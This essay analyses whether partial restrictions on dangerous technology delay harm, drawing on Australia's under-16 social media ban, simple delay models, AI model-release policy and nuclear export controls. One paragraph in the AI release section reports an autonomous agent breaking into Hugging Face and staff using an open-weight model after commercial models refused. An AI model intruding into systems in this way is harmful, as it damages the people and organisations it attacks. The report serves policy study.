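# Partial restrictions on dangerous technology: whether they buy time and how to judge them

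## Two views of restrictions that leak

Governments restrict dangerous technologies by licensing exports, banning classes of weapon, inspecting factories, requiring prescriptions for medicines and prosecuting dealers. Hardly any of these rules hold completely. Smugglers move goods, states cheat on treaties, and buyers find substitutes. A *partial restriction* limits access to a technology, but some people evade it or it leaves some routes open, and everybody involved knows this. People have long argued in much the same terms about whether such rules are worth having, over uranium enrichment, nerve gas, heroin, refrigerants, encryption software and, most recently, AI. Supporters think a leaky restriction still delays harm, while opponents think it burdens the law-abiding without stopping the most dangerous people.

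In a current case, much milder than any of those, both sides can find support in the same numbers. Since 10 December 2025, Australian law has required certain social media platforms to take reasonable steps to keep under-16s from holding accounts. The eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online-safety regulator, surveyed families just before that date and again about three months after it. The share of children aged 10 to 15 with an account on at least one restricted platform fell from 52.4% to 42.1%, according to *Early days, early insights* (2026). Children can often browse social media without logging in, and the share using it fell less, from 85.9% to 81.5%, according to the regulator's statement *Early insights from eSafety's comprehensive evaluation project*. The regulator also warns there that three months is too early to judge the policy.

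In Mint's *Social-media curbs for kids are not working in Asia*, Harini Naidu, a mother of two teenagers, complains that the rules "literally did nothing". Her son lost his YouTube account but watches videos without logging in, and her 15-year-old daughter kept her accounts on four platforms. Peter Malinauskas, the state premier whose plan led to Australia's national law, acknowledges that children get around it. "But they're doing it less than what they otherwise would," he says in CBS News' *Australia's under-16 social media ban faces compliance challenges*. Reddit and a civil liberties group have challenged the law in Australia's High Court, according to the International Business Times' *Australia's High Court Begins Two-Day Hearing on Under-16 Social Media Ban Challenge*.

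So: when many people get round a restriction, does it still do enough good to justify what it costs?

Malinauskas's "otherwise" is hard to test because it is a claim about the *counterfactual*, what would have happened without the restriction, which nobody has observed. A restriction's *leak rate* is the share of the restricted flow (goods, knowledge or access) that still reaches the people the rule is supposed to shut out. If nothing would have changed between the two surveys without the law, its leak rate is about 80% counting accounts and about 95% counting use. That assumption is probably a little unfair to the law, since the children in the second survey were some months older and children tend to open accounts as they grow. But a smaller University of Newcastle study, which followed 408 people aged 12 to 17, also found insufficient evidence of any substantial early effect, according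 to Khaama Press' *Kids Are Getting Around Australia’s Social Media Ban*.

### The case for a leaky rule

Stripped of any particular technology, the argument for partial restrictions goes like this:

1. Getting round a restriction costs money, time or skill.
2. Those costs stop some actors altogether and slow others down.
3. Harm that comes later is either less harm in total, or harm for which people have had time to prepare.
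4. So a restriction need not be perfect to be worth having.

Each of the three premises is an empirical claim, and each can fail.

The Australian figures give some reason to doubt premise 1, which people tend to take for granted. Among children who still had accounts, the most common explanation was that the platform had not yet asked them to confirm their age (50.2%). Another 37.1% had listed their age as 16 or over, which takes a few seconds. Few had used a VPN, software that disguises a user's location. KJR, a software-testing company, opened 50 accounts in Australia for a user who claimed to be 16; Mint reports that only one site did any checking and that all 50 accounts stayed active. A child who keeps an account by doing nothing has spent no effort or money on evasion, so premise 2 doesn't apply. A buyer of smuggled centrifuge parts, by contrast, needs front companies and false papers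 and must pay middlemen.

Premise 2 is more plausible in general, but how much it matters depends on where the harm comes from. The difficulty of evading a restriction mostly deters people who are less motivated. If the harm is spread thinly over a great many ordinary users, deterring the least motivated fifth of them is a real gain. The Australian government seems to have had this in mind when it likened its law to minimum drinking ages, which teenagers also break. *Gov defends social media ban after study shows most teens still online* (iTnews, 2026) reports the comparison. If a single competent group could do most of the damage, discouraging everyone else achieves very little unless the restriction also delays that group.

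Here, *delay* means this lost time, measured from when an actor would have gained a capability without the restriction to when it gains it with the restriction. Under premise 3, delay is valuable for two reasons. Some harms accumulate year by year, so each year of delay avoids a year's harm. Other harms come as a single disaster, and delaying it is mainly useful if people use the time to prepare, such as by stockpiling a vaccine or repairing vulnerable software. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the AI-policy researcher Helen Toner calls one such interval an *adaptation buffer*, the time between the first demonstration (or clear forecast) of a dangerous AI capability and its wide availability, in which people can build defences. Premise 3 depends on the unstated assumption that they will build them.

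### Five objections

Opponents make at least five claims, often together. The claims are worth separating because they need different evidence and a couple of them compete with each other.

The most familiar objection is that determined people get through and the rule binds only the law-abiding. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, in an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, make a version of this objection to limits on what AI companies may release. Confirming it would require showing that the people the rule targeted obtained the technology at about the time they would have anyway, in the quantity and quality they wanted, while legitimate users lost sales, research or treatment. Stories of successful smuggling don't show this, because the restriction still considerably hindered a smuggler who paid three times the normal price, waited two years and received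 second-rate parts. Price premiums, long waits, poor substitutes and stalled projects among the intended targets are evidence against the objection, and their absence is evidence for it.

With information, one leak may be enough, because a copied file can be given to the whole world for free, while a smuggled machine is still only one machine. An *open-weight model*, an AI model whose trained parameters anyone can download, is the extreme case, because the developer cannot later withdraw access. A leak rate isn't much use here, since it stays near zero until the first copy escapes and then jumps. It is more useful to look at what people managed to do with the copy. The objection is right if outsiders put leaked material to work quickly and without help, and wrong, or at least incomplete, if they got stuck. They might get stuck because, as Kapoor and Narayanan themselves point out, a biological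 attack also takes materials, specialised equipment and tacit know-how, the practical skill that people learn by doing and rarely manage to write down.

*Displacement* happens when a restriction leads users or producers to move to another product, place or method, and the objection is that they move to something worse. The regulator's surveys in Australia showed some early movement. The share of children using Pinterest, which the regulator had not listed as a restricted platform, rose from 16.6% to 21.8%, and BeReal's share rose from 0.2% to 2.2%. Children also reported using messaging services and online games more often. But the objection depends on the substitute being worse, and it would take some argument to establish that Pinterest is worse for a child than TikTok. To confirm the objection, researchers would have to show that the substitute grew when and where the restriction took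 hold, and that it did enough extra damage per user to increase total harm. If total harm fell, the objection fails, even though some people may have moved to something worse.

Mint concludes that fears of children moving to less safe platforms have proved mostly unfounded, largely because so many never left the old ones. A child who kept her Instagram account has not been driven anywhere, so it is hard to argue both that a rule is so leaky that nobody notices it and that it is driving the same people to worse places.

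The objection about self-sufficiency is that a country cut off from a product will build its own industry, and the supplier will lose both the sales and the leverage. It applies mainly to states and large firms. Many restrictions depend on a *chokepoint*, an input that is hard to replace and that few suppliers make, so that whoever controls it controls what others can make from it. Advanced chips are the current example, because they provide *compute*, the computing power that developers use to train or run AI models. Governments often announce plans for self-sufficiency whether or not anyone is restricting them, so a restriction should not be blamed for a programme that was already under way. The objection gains support if spending and output rose well above the earlier plans after the restriction began, and if the domestic product then replaced the import in demanding uses. If the country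 is still buying or smuggling the foreign product years later, that is evidence against the objection. Even where the objection is right, the target may have spent some years without a good substitute, and those years must be counted in the restriction's favour.

Another worry is that a leaky rule needs increasingly intrusive enforcement. Toner argues that an attempt to keep a dangerous AI capability from spreading indefinitely would become "more and more invasive—and less and less effective" as the capability got cheaper. Australia has moved towards more enforcement. Within a year of the law taking effect, the government had doubled the maximum fine to A$109.2 million and given the regulator power to demand documents and summon current or former employees; the communications minister also expected court action against five platforms, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to sue Facebook,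 TikTok for alleged breaches of ban*. A separate law on harmful content lets the regulator investigate platforms through fake accounts, which an industry group calls a serious privacy problem in Daily Maverick's *Australia passes law forcing internet platforms to take down harmful content* (2026). In an opinion piece summarised by Khaama Press, the researchers Michal Luria, Aliya Bhatia and danah boyd argue that closing every loophole would force more people to hand over identity documents and push young users towards less-moderated sites.

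Still, these powers apply to companies, not children, who face no penalty, and one round of tightening in a new law's first year is weak evidence of a trend. If the objection is right, powers should widen repeatedly while the leak rate holds steady or rises. If the platforms start checking ages, fewer children hold accounts, and the regulator then needs no further powers, Australia will be evidence against the objection. So would any restriction that has run for decades with roughly its original powers.

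### Compared with what?

Much of this argument goes wrong because people compare a restriction with an option that isn't available. In *Information and Efficiency*, the economist Harold Demsetz (1969) called this mistake the nirvana approach. He complained that much writing on public policy treated the choice as one "between an ideal norm and an existing 'imperfect' institutional arrangement". He wanted a "comparative institution" approach, which compares real arrangements with each other.

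Demsetz was responding to another economist, Kenneth Arrow, who had argued in 1962 that free enterprise would invest too little in invention and that government or some other non-commercial body should therefore finance research. Demsetz replied that examining free enterprise alone cannot show whether government would do better. The Fraser Institute's *The Nirvana Approach* (2023) compares Arrow to a figure-skating judge who notices some faults in the first contestant's performance and awards the prize to the second before the second has skated.

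Demsetz listed three fallacies to which the nirvana approach is prone, and they also apply to restrictions. The first is that the grass is always greener, as when someone sees that a rule leaks and concludes that repeal or a different policy would be better, without having examined either. The second is the free lunch, which in this case means counting every leak as a defect, as though stopping it cost nothing. Demsetz gave the example of iron ore, some of which miners leave in the ground because raising it costs too much, and nobody calls mining inefficient for that reason. If closing the last few routes of evasion would cost more than the harm that comes through them, the sensible leak rate is above zero. The third is that people could be different, as when someone proposes a policy that would work only if teenagers lost interest in one another or smugglers lost interest in money.

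Demsetz still allowed using an ideal as a standard, so long as one measures all the practical alternatives against it. The Conversable Economist reproduces the passage in *Harold Demsetz dissecting the nirvana viewpoint* (2021).

Defenders of leaky restrictions like to invoke this argument, but it can also count against such restrictions. People would take other measures without the rule, so defenders can't assume that the alternative to an imperfect rule is nothing. Before the Australian law existed, Naidu was already restricting her son's Wi-Fi and turning the internet off at night. The law's challengers in the High Court propose parental-consent tools, digital literacy teaching and targeted content moderation. Those measures would leak too, so the fair comparison is between a leaky account ban and leaky parental controls, each with its drawbacks, or between either one alone and both together.

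A restriction can also change how much else people do about the danger. It may give them time to prepare, or it may persuade them that somebody has dealt with the problem. A defender of the restriction has to investigate which of these happens in each case.

### Four things a restriction can do

People who ask whether a restriction "works" may mean any of four things: that it prevents an actor from getting a technology, delays the actor, reduces the scale on which the actor can use it, or raises the chance of detecting the attempt. A restriction can fail at one of these and still be quite good at another.

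Most people picture restrictions as preventing a technology altogether, and some technologies do never arrive. The AI-governance researcher Matthijs Maas has compiled a long list of technologies that were delayed, abandoned or left unbuilt, including nuclear-powered aircraft and most of the 31 to 38 or so nuclear weapons programmes that states undertook or considered. The list usefully counters the idea that people will build whatever they can, but it cannot give a success rate because it leaves out failed attempts at restraint. In several of his cases, the obstacle was also cost or bureaucratic infighting rather than a rule.

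Delay is easy to miss because, unlike with prevention, the actor eventually gets the technology. Once a country has the weapon or the chip, a casual observer can hardly tell whether a restriction held it up for ten years or ten days. Distinguishing the two requires an estimate of when the country would have succeeded without the restriction.

Toner considers export controls on advanced chips useless for stopping anyone from stacking eight of them in a basement, but much more realistic for limiting who can build a cluster of hundreds of thousands. She uses this example to distinguish two policy aims. A *fixed-capability target* means keeping a given level of capability from spreading, however cheap it becomes. A *frontier target* concerns only the most advanced systems at any moment. The same small flow of smuggled chips could defeat a policy with a fixed-capability target but barely affect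 one with a frontier target, so the leak rate alone isn't enough to judge whether a restriction has failed.

People most often overlook the effect of restrictions on detection. An inspector learns little from a legal purchase, but someone buying illegally has to use false invoices, odd shipping routes and companies with no obvious business, which leave traces that an investigator can follow. A restriction can therefore give investigators information even when the goods get through. But it can also drive use out of sight. In Australia, the share of parents who did not know that their child had used social media in the past four weeks rose from 23.3% before the law to 33.3% three months after it. The increase appeared only among parents of girls and parents of children aged 10 to 12.

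## What a delay is worth and how it is measured

The Australian surveys counted the children who got round the ban but couldn't show how long it delayed children from opening accounts. The argument for a leaky rule depends on that delay. A restriction that leaks a lot can still cause a long delay, and one that leaks very little can cause only a short one. The relation between leak rate and delay depends on what is leaking, as three small models show. Their numbers are illustrations, not estimates of any real restriction.

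### Goods, secrets and falling costs

Suppose a state needs N centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, and could buy r of them a year on an open market. It would wait N/r years. If a control lets through only a fraction L of its orders (the leak rate), it would wait N/(rL) years. If N and r are both 1,000, the wait is one year on the open market and three years under a control that lets a third of the orders through, a delay of two years. With a leak rate of 80%, the wait is only fifteen months, a delay of three months.

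The wait also grows with N, so the same smuggling route can be enough for one buyer and useless to another. If smugglers bring in 1,000 chips a year, someone who needs eight (Toner's basement) gets them in three days, and someone who needs 100,000 waits a century. In practice, the second buyer would order more, find other smugglers or build a factory. If the state in the first example triples its orders and still receives a third of them, its wait returns to one year. The formula holds r fixed, so it tends to overstate the delay for a buyer with money to spare.

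The delay gained by keeping a secret depends on how many people hold it. Suppose n people hold a dangerous file, and each leaks it, by accident or on purpose, at a rate of h a year. The average wait for the first leak is 1/(nh). At a rate of 5% a year, that is two years with ten holders and twenty years with one. The file can get out sooner than the average, and with ten holders there is a 39% chance that it does so within the first year.

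Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, used nearly the same formula to estimate how long conspiracies of different sizes could stay secret. He estimated h from three secrets that came out: the US National Security Agency's (NSA) internet surveillance, the Tuskegee study (in which American health officials left men with syphilis untreated), and faulty forensic work at the FBI. The first two gave about 4 leaks per million people per year and the third about 245. Part of the difference arises because Grimes, who wanted a low estimate, counted all 30,000 NSA staff as holders, though he thought far fewer knew. The sample also biases h upward, because it can't include secrets that nobody ever exposed. So h is hard to know even roughly, but an organisation can at least count its holders and reduce their number.

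Neither version includes outsiders who work out the technology for themselves. If they do so at a rate of 0.5 a year, that rate is added to the holders' rate, and the average wait with a single holder drops from twenty years to 1/(0.05 + 0.5), or about 1.8 years. Cutting the number of holders from ten to one would then lengthen the average wait by ten months instead of eighteen years.

In the third model, the restriction only makes the technology k times as expensive, while the technology gets g times cheaper every year. An actor can afford it once the cost has fallen to the actor's budget. With the restriction, the cost has to fall by a further factor of k, which takes ln k / ln g years. For k = 10, that is 2.1 years if costs fall threefold a year and one year if they fall tenfold. The budget cancels out, so rich and poor actors are delayed by the same amount, though their delays begin at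 different dates. Returns diminish sharply, since making the technology a hundred times as expensive instead of ten times only doubles the delay.

When the target is a fixed capability, the delay ends once the actor can afford the technology. The delay can last longer for a frontier target, because an actor whose costs are always ten times higher stays about two years behind as long as the control remains in place and costs keep falling threefold each year. Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024), in *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, likewise think that controls on relative performance may stay feasible after controls on an absolute level have become impractical.

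### What the time buys

Suppose people finish building defences at a rate of m a year and the dangerous capability reaches attackers at a rate of s a year, where a rate of 0.5 means an average wait of two years. If both rates are constant and the two events are independent, the chance that defence comes first is m/(m + s). With m = 0.5 and s = 1, that chance is one third, and a restriction that halves s raises it to one half.

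Only the ratio of m to s matters here, so doubling the speed of the defenders would have had the same effect as halving the speed of spread. Anyone proposing a restriction should therefore compare it with spending the same money on defence. The restriction matters most when m and s are close. Halving s from 1 to 0.5 raises the chance only from 5% to 9% if m is 0.05, and from 91% to 95% if m is 10.

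If nobody uses the time, m is zero, defence never arrives before the threat, and the restriction's only value is in postponing harm. That value can still be large if the harm recurs every year. If the harm is a single disaster that will come anyway, postponing it helps only to the extent that people care less about later harm or enjoy the years in between.

Climate economists have estimated the value of delay. *The Social Value of Temporary Carbon Removals and Delayed Emissions* (Groom and Venmans, 2025) compares temporary carbon removals with permanent ones by the climate damage each avoids. Storing 2.5 tonnes of carbon dioxide for fifty years compensates for emitting one tonne, according to LSE's *The social value of offsets*, which describes earlier work by the same two economists. By that ratio, delaying an emission by fifty years is worth about 40% of preventing it, though few restrictions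 on technology are likely to achieve so long a delay.

A restriction is worth having if these gains outweigh the benefits that legitimate users lose, the cost of enforcement, any extra harm from displacement, and the harm from false security. Suppose a disaster would do 300 units of harm and a restriction halves s as above. The restriction raises the chance of being ready by one sixth, which is worth 50 units. The race lasts 1/(m + s) years on average, which is one year here, so a restriction that is lifted when the race ends is worth having if these losses total less than 50 units a year.

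A false sense of security could cancel this gain. If people relax because a restriction is in place, and m falls from 0.5 to 0.25 while s falls from 1 to 0.5, the chance that defence comes first returns to one third. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer, then at the Norwegian Defence University College, warns of such an effect in *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a 2011 International Security policy brief on air strikes against nuclear sites. She accepts that strikes can buy time but questions what purpose that would serve.

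*Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) proposes a way to weigh lost benefits against prevented harm. It starts from the Misuse-Use Tradeoff, the idea that nearly every attempt to stop bad uses of AI hinders good ones too. The method multiplies two ratios. The Value Ratio is the harm from misuse divided by the value of legitimate use. The Targetedness Ratio is the percentage by which a measure reduces misuse, divided by the percentage by which it reduces use. (This follows the paper's formula; its verbal definition inverts the ratio.) If misuse does 20 units of harm and use brings 100 units of benefit, the Value Ratio is 0.2. A filter that removes half the misuse and 5% of the use has a Targetedness Ratio of 10. The product is 2, because the filter prevents 10 units of harm and loses 5 units of benefit.

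Anderljung and Hazell think restricting a capability is warranted when the potential harm is large, later measures such as protecting victims or punishing culprits are not enough, and someone can find a targeted way to intervene. Software that predicts toxins meets these conditions fairly well. In 2021 two researchers reversed a setting in their drug-discovery program so that it selected for toxicity, and within hours it had listed more than 40,000 toxins on an old laptop. Because chemical attacks are difficult to defend against, Anderljung and Hazell would offer such programs only through a monitored service. A determined group could still train its own, but Anderljung and Hazell think it is worth reducing the number of people able to do this harm. Spear phishing, in which fraudsters tailor messages to one victim, meets the conditions poorly. A filter can hardly tell such a message from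 marketing, and better screening of incoming mail may do more good.

These ratios don't include time. A measure that stops all misuse for two years and none afterwards looks excellent when measured over two years and poor over twenty. The ratios also add all legitimate use together, although some legitimate users may be building the defences.

### When defenders wait too

If defenders need the restricted technology, a restriction lowers m as well as s. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) models this possibility. An AI company already has a system that is useful for both attack and defence, and it can do one of four things: keep the system behind a controlled service, give it to selected defenders first and publish it later, publish the weights with safeguards, or publish them with hardly any. In the model, sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can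 look for a substitute if the company withholds the system, while opportunistic attackers mostly use whatever is easy to get. The defenders are numerous and scattered, like the volunteers who maintain much of the world's software.

In Commey's model, sophisticated attackers under restriction find an adequate substitute at a rate of s a year and defenders at a rate of d. (Commey uses other symbols.) They may build their own system, steal one, buy access through a middleman or wait for a foreign company to release something comparable, and the rates of independent routes add up. Commey discounts later access at a yearly rate ρ, so attackers get a fraction s/(s + ρ) of the discounted access they would have had with the system from the start, and defenders get d/(d + ρ). The fraction rises with the rate, so restriction gives attackers an access advantage exactly when they find substitutes faster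 than defenders do (s > d). His baseline values, which he offers only as illustrations, are s = 0.95, d = 0.70 and ρ = 0.35. With these values, attackers wait a little over a year on average and defenders almost a year and a half, which leaves them with 73% and 67% of full discounted access.

Something like this happened in July 2026, when an autonomous agent broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Its staff asked commercial AI models to help reconstruct the attack, but the models refused because the records contained real attack commands. The staff completed the reconstruction with GLM 5.2, an open-weight model they ran themselves. OpenAI later traced the intrusion mainly to an internal model it had been running with reduced safeguards. Commey recounts the incident but points out that it can't show how often safeguards obstruct defenders, or for how long.

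He also compares how much release would help attackers and defenders. Under restriction, the chance that attackers still lack a substitute after t years is e^(−st), and release reduces it to zero. At the baseline rates, release raises the attackers' chance of having the capability one year later by 39 percentage points and the defenders' by 50. If the capability is equally useful to both, the group that would be slower to get a substitute gains more from release.

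Commey shows that the company shouldn't necessarily publish just because attackers find substitutes faster than defenders. Opportunistic attackers have almost no substitutes, so release gives them nearly the whole capability. Nobody can recall published weights. The capability may also be more useful for attack than for defence. In one of his examples, attackers substitute four times as fast as defenders (s = 2, d = 0.5), but the capability is five times as useful to attackers, so release helps them slightly more than it helps defenders (0.68 against 0.61 after a year).

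In a simplified version, where harm rises in proportion to capability, he works out when the speed of substitution determines whether release or control is better. If sophisticated attackers already have a substitute, release gives them nothing, so its value depends on whether the gains to defenders and ordinary users outweigh opportunistic misuse and irreversible losses. If that balance is negative, release is worse however fast attackers find substitutes. If it is positive enough to outweigh even the harm of giving attackers something they could never have got elsewhere, release is always better. Between these cases, control is better below a single threshold for s, and release is better above it.

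Commey then compares the four policies in a fuller model at 2,048 combinations of thirteen inputs. Open weights with safeguards come out best in 43.6% of them, the defender-first policy in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and open weights with minimal restrictions in 6.8%. He warns against reading these shares as probabilities, and they vary considerably with the ranges he allows for the inputs. Controlled access comes out best in 7.7% of cases with narrow ranges and 32.3% with wide ones. Its share falls when attackers substitute faster relative to defenders, from 25.3% in the slowest quarter of the range to 12.9% in the fastest. It depends more on opportunistic misuse, rising from 2.5% in the lowest quarter of that range to 38.2% in the highest. Knowing only that sophisticated attackers can get round a restriction is therefore little help in deciding whether to keep it.

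The defender-first policy creates a useful head start only if the selected defenders have protection in place before attackers find a substitute and before the company publishes. If defenders deploy at rate m, attackers find substitutes at rate s, and the window lasts w years, the chance of this is m/(m + s) × (1 − e^(−(m + s)w)). An endless window gives m/(m + s), the chance in the simple race. With Commey's baseline values (m = 2.5, s = 0.95), six months give a 60% chance and a year gives 70%. With slow defenders and fast attackers (m = 0.5, s = 4), a year gives only 11%, and no extension could raise the chance above one in nine, or about 11.1%. Commey therefore wants companies to tie such windows to milestones, such as tested patches and the number of systems protected, not just to the calendar.

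The assumptions limit how far the results apply. Commey treats the groups' searches as independent, but when a foreign company releases a comparable system, attackers and defenders can get it on the same day. Commey also assumes constant rates, so an attacker is as likely to succeed in the first week as in any later one, which suits theft better than a project that must first collect thousands of machines. Other assumptions are that access is all or nothing, that the company keeps to its announced policy, and that the selected defenders neither leak the system nor install patches that don't work. At the discount rate of 35%, which is very high, harm ten years away counts for about 3% of the same harm today, so lasting damage enters mainly through a separate one-off loss that the modeller has to choose. Nobody has measured the main inputs. Commey lists six missing quantities, including the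 time that sophisticated attackers need to find a substitute and the time that defenders need to turn access into working protection.

### Estimating a delay that nobody can observe

The delay from a restriction is the time between when something would have happened without it and when it did happen. The first date has to be estimated, and the crudest way is to compare the situation before and after the restriction, as the Australian regulator did. This works if nothing else was changing, which is rarely true of a technology that gets cheaper every year. The number of people who have the technology may keep rising after the restriction begins and still be far below what it would have been without it.

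Comparison groups deal with some of this. In *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023), West, Wunder and colleagues examined forest protection projects in six countries. The projects sold carbon credits calculated from forecasts of how much forest would disappear without them. For each site, West and colleagues built a "synthetic control", a combination of unprotected areas chosen so that its past deforestation matched the site's, and compared later deforestation in the two. Only six of the 26 sites showed some evidence of reduced deforestation. For the 18 projects with enough published data, the forecasts implied up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the comparison supported only 5.5 million, or 6.2%.

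Treating an old forecast as the counterfactual exaggerated the benefit about sixteenfold. West and colleagues suggest several reasons: the forecasters extended alarming past trends, the projects usually kept the same baseline for ten years while conditions changed, and some sellers may have inflated the threat to earn more. Officials who run a restriction have a similar temptation to inflate the threat. It is easy to make the same mistake with nuclear weapons by crediting export controls with preventing every new nuclear power that President Kennedy feared in the 1960s but that never appeared.

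Good comparison groups are often hard to find for restrictions on technology. There may be only one country under embargo, and displacement can distort the comparison. If smugglers or drug users move from the restricted place to the unrestricted one, harm rises there, and the restriction looks more effective than it is.

Where there is nothing to compare, analysts can simulate the project they want to delay. Brown, Carlyle and colleagues (2009), in *Interdicting a Nuclear-Weapons Project*, describe a bomb programme as a project manager would, as a network of tasks, some of which have to wait for others. The longest chain of tasks determines the finishing date, so a six-month problem with a task outside that chain may not delay the bomb at all. In their model, one side uses a limited budget to disrupt tasks and delay the finish as long as possible, while the other sees the disruption and re-plans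 to finish as early as it can. The researchers applied the model to a published case with three alternative ways of enriching uranium. One task, the loading of the linked enrichment stages, was a weak point for all three at every level of effort. Gutin, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2015), in *Interdiction Games on Markovian PERT Networks*, later studied a version with uncertain task times.

This method accounts for the other side re-planning, so it doesn't assume that a blocked buyer simply waits. But its estimate is only as accurate as the analyst's list of tasks and durations, and it describes a well-run project. Real projects can be chaotic, and an attack or embargo can persuade a government to spend far more on them.

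Archives sometimes reveal this decades later. In 1981 Israel bombed Osirak, an Iraqi research reactor. In *Revisiting Osirak*, Braut-Hegghammer (2011) used new Iraqi sources to dispute the prevailing accounts of the result. The attack forced Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, but it also triggered a secret weapons programme. Ten years later Iraq was on the threshold of a nuclear weapons capability, despite gross inefficiencies in the programme. An analyst who looked only at the technical route would have found a delay. If Braut-Hegghammer is right that Iraq had no weapons programme before the attack, the bombing may have brought an Iraqi bomb closer.

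Those inefficiencies show how easily a restriction can get credit for a delay that had other causes. Iraq took many years partly because its programme was badly run, so bombs and export controls don't account for all of the delay. West and colleagues describe the same problem in Brazil, where government policies after 2004 greatly reduced deforestation. Conservation projects there had based their baselines on the earlier, higher rates, so their performance looked better than it was.

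Analysts also overestimate a delay when they count only detected leaks. Suppose the state that wants 1,000 centrifuges orders 1,000 a year, and investigators know of 100 that got through in a year. They may put the leak rate at 10% and expect the state to need ten years. If another 400 got through unnoticed, it needs only two. Detected leaks can also fall without total leaks falling. Braut-Hegghammer warns in her policy brief that attacks can drive a nuclear programme to underground sites, where outsiders find it harder to judge its progress.

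## Nuclear weapons: export controls, inspections and sabotage

Governments have tried to stop the spread of nuclear weapons since 1945, so this case has one of the longest records of any partial restriction. In the worst breach, a Pakistani metallurgist sold uranium-enrichment equipment to three countries. Yet only nine states have nuclear weapons today, and several programmes that once looked threatening took decades or failed. Scholars disagree about how much of this was due to the controls.

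### The material and the controls on it

A nuclear weapon needs either highly enriched uranium or separated plutonium. Less than 1% of natural uranium is uranium-235. Fuel for most power reactors contains 3% to 5%, and weapons generally use about 90%. Plutonium forms inside reactors, and the operator has to separate it from the used fuel in a reprocessing plant. *The gas centrifuge and nuclear weapons proliferation* (Wood, Glaser and Kemp, 2008) explains that producing one of these materials is the hardest step in building a weapon. Most of the scientific secrets of the first bombs came out long ago, but a government that knows them still can't build a bomb without the material, so the material is the chokepoint. Uranium is also easier to monitor than a computer file because inspectors can weigh and seal it.

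Most of the recent programmes that enriched uranium have used gas centrifuges. These are fast-spinning cylinders that each separate the isotopes slightly, so a plant needs thousands of them. Other methods have been hard to develop even for rich countries. The United States gave up on its laser enrichment programme in 1999, after 27 years and more than $2 billion, according to Acton in *Governance of Dual-Use Technologies*.

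The legal basis for the controls is the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), in force since 1970. It let the five states that had tested a weapon before 1967 keep theirs. All other members agreed not to acquire any in return for promised access to civilian nuclear technology. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), a UN-linked body, checks that members do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons. Its inspectors compare a country's accounts with their own measurements and use cameras and seals to watch the material between visits. For the treaty's first two decades they looked almost entirely at what governments had declared, and Iraq ran a large secret programme in the 1980s without the agency noticing. The IAEA has since gained wider powers, but only in countries that accept them.

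Export controls cover the equipment. In 1974 India tested a nuclear device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporting countries then formed what became the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which agrees common rules on selling reactors, enrichment machinery and some materials with ordinary industrial uses. The US Congress also began to require sanctions on countries that sought the bomb. When these measures seemed insufficient, some governments resorted to sabotage and air strikes.

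Export controls mainly slow a weapons programme down, and inspections make it more likely that somebody notices it in time. Sanctions are meant to affect whether a government wants to start or continue a programme.

### Kennedy's forecast

In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President Kennedy told reporters that a president in the 1970s might face a world with 15, 20 or 25 nuclear powers. In 2026 there are nine: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea. The difference between 25 and nine does not by itself show that controls stopped sixteen countries from getting nuclear weapons.

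But Kennedy was warning about what might happen if policy failed, and he wanted support for a nuclear test ban. Forecasts of the time also tended to count the countries that could build a bomb. A US government report from February 1960, available online from the Wilson Center, estimated that the gas centrifuge would enable as many as 20 to 30 foreign countries to produce weapons material. Many of those countries turned out not to want nuclear weapons, or not enough to pay for them.

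The political scientist Jacques Hymans, in *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation*, counts only seventeen "dedicated" projects since the start of the nuclear age, meaning those in which the top political leadership clearly committed itself to producing a bomb. Ten succeeded, including the one in South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons. The controls and everything else together therefore stopped at most seven dedicated projects, and one of those, Iran's, isn't over. Most of the additional nuclear powers Kennedy warned of never made a serious attempt. The controls may have discouraged some of them, but we can't tell how many from the gap between his 25 and the actual nine.

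### The Khan network

In 1974 Abdul Qadeer Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist working in the Netherlands, gained access to centrifuge designs belonging to Urenco, a European enrichment company. He took what he had learned back to Pakistan and ran its enrichment programme. From about 1987 he and a group of foreign middlemen and manufacturers also sold the technology, first to Iran and later to North Korea and Libya. The United States and other governments broke up the network in 2003 and 2004.

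The export controls almost completely failed to keep equipment from the network's customers. Libya bought a full kit for an industrial-scale enrichment plant and received blueprints for a weapon, but it made almost no headway. Hymans recounts that when Muammar Gaddafi gave up the programme in 2003, inspectors found much of the equipment still in its packing crates. An American commission on intelligence later cautioned against assuming that a state that can buy the parts can also make them work.

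Iran did much more with its purchases, but slowly. According to Montgomery's *Nonproliferation Implications of the Spread of Emerging Technologies*, it recognised that the machine it had bought was a poor design, but could not test one based on a newer design until 2009. North Korea chose a better Pakistani model and was probably making the parts itself by about 2009. Its first nuclear test, in 2006, used plutonium, so Khan's help did not bring that test forward. His help probably did allow North Korea to build a larger stockpile afterwards.

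Montgomery goes further and calls the spread of these centrifuges a success for nonproliferation. Khan had stolen incomplete plans for a design that Urenco had already abandoned, and he lacked the tacit know-how of the engineers who had made it. Pakistan dropped work on a simpler centrifuge to pursue the stolen design, and had to change the rest of its enrichment plans to fit it. Montgomery cites an estimate by the nuclear engineer R. Scott Kemp that Pakistan's eventual design took six years, compared with an average of two for countries that developed simple machines themselves. Iran and Libya bought parts for these centrifuges and had the same difficulties.

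The network also left investigators many leads, because its customers all needed the same components. By 2000, American and British intelligence knew that Khan was shipping technology to Libya. In 2003 they tracked centrifuge parts from the factory to a German-owned ship, the BBC China, and had it stopped. Discovering the supplier also exposed the buyers, and knowledge of the centrifuge design they shared later helped saboteurs in Iran.

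Montgomery's conclusion is convincing for Libya, which had never built its plant and so lost nothing by giving it up, but less so for Iran. Khan's help slowed Iran down only if Iran would otherwise have built a simple centrifuge of its own, quickly and competently. Without his help, Iran might have gone another ten years without a significant enrichment programme.

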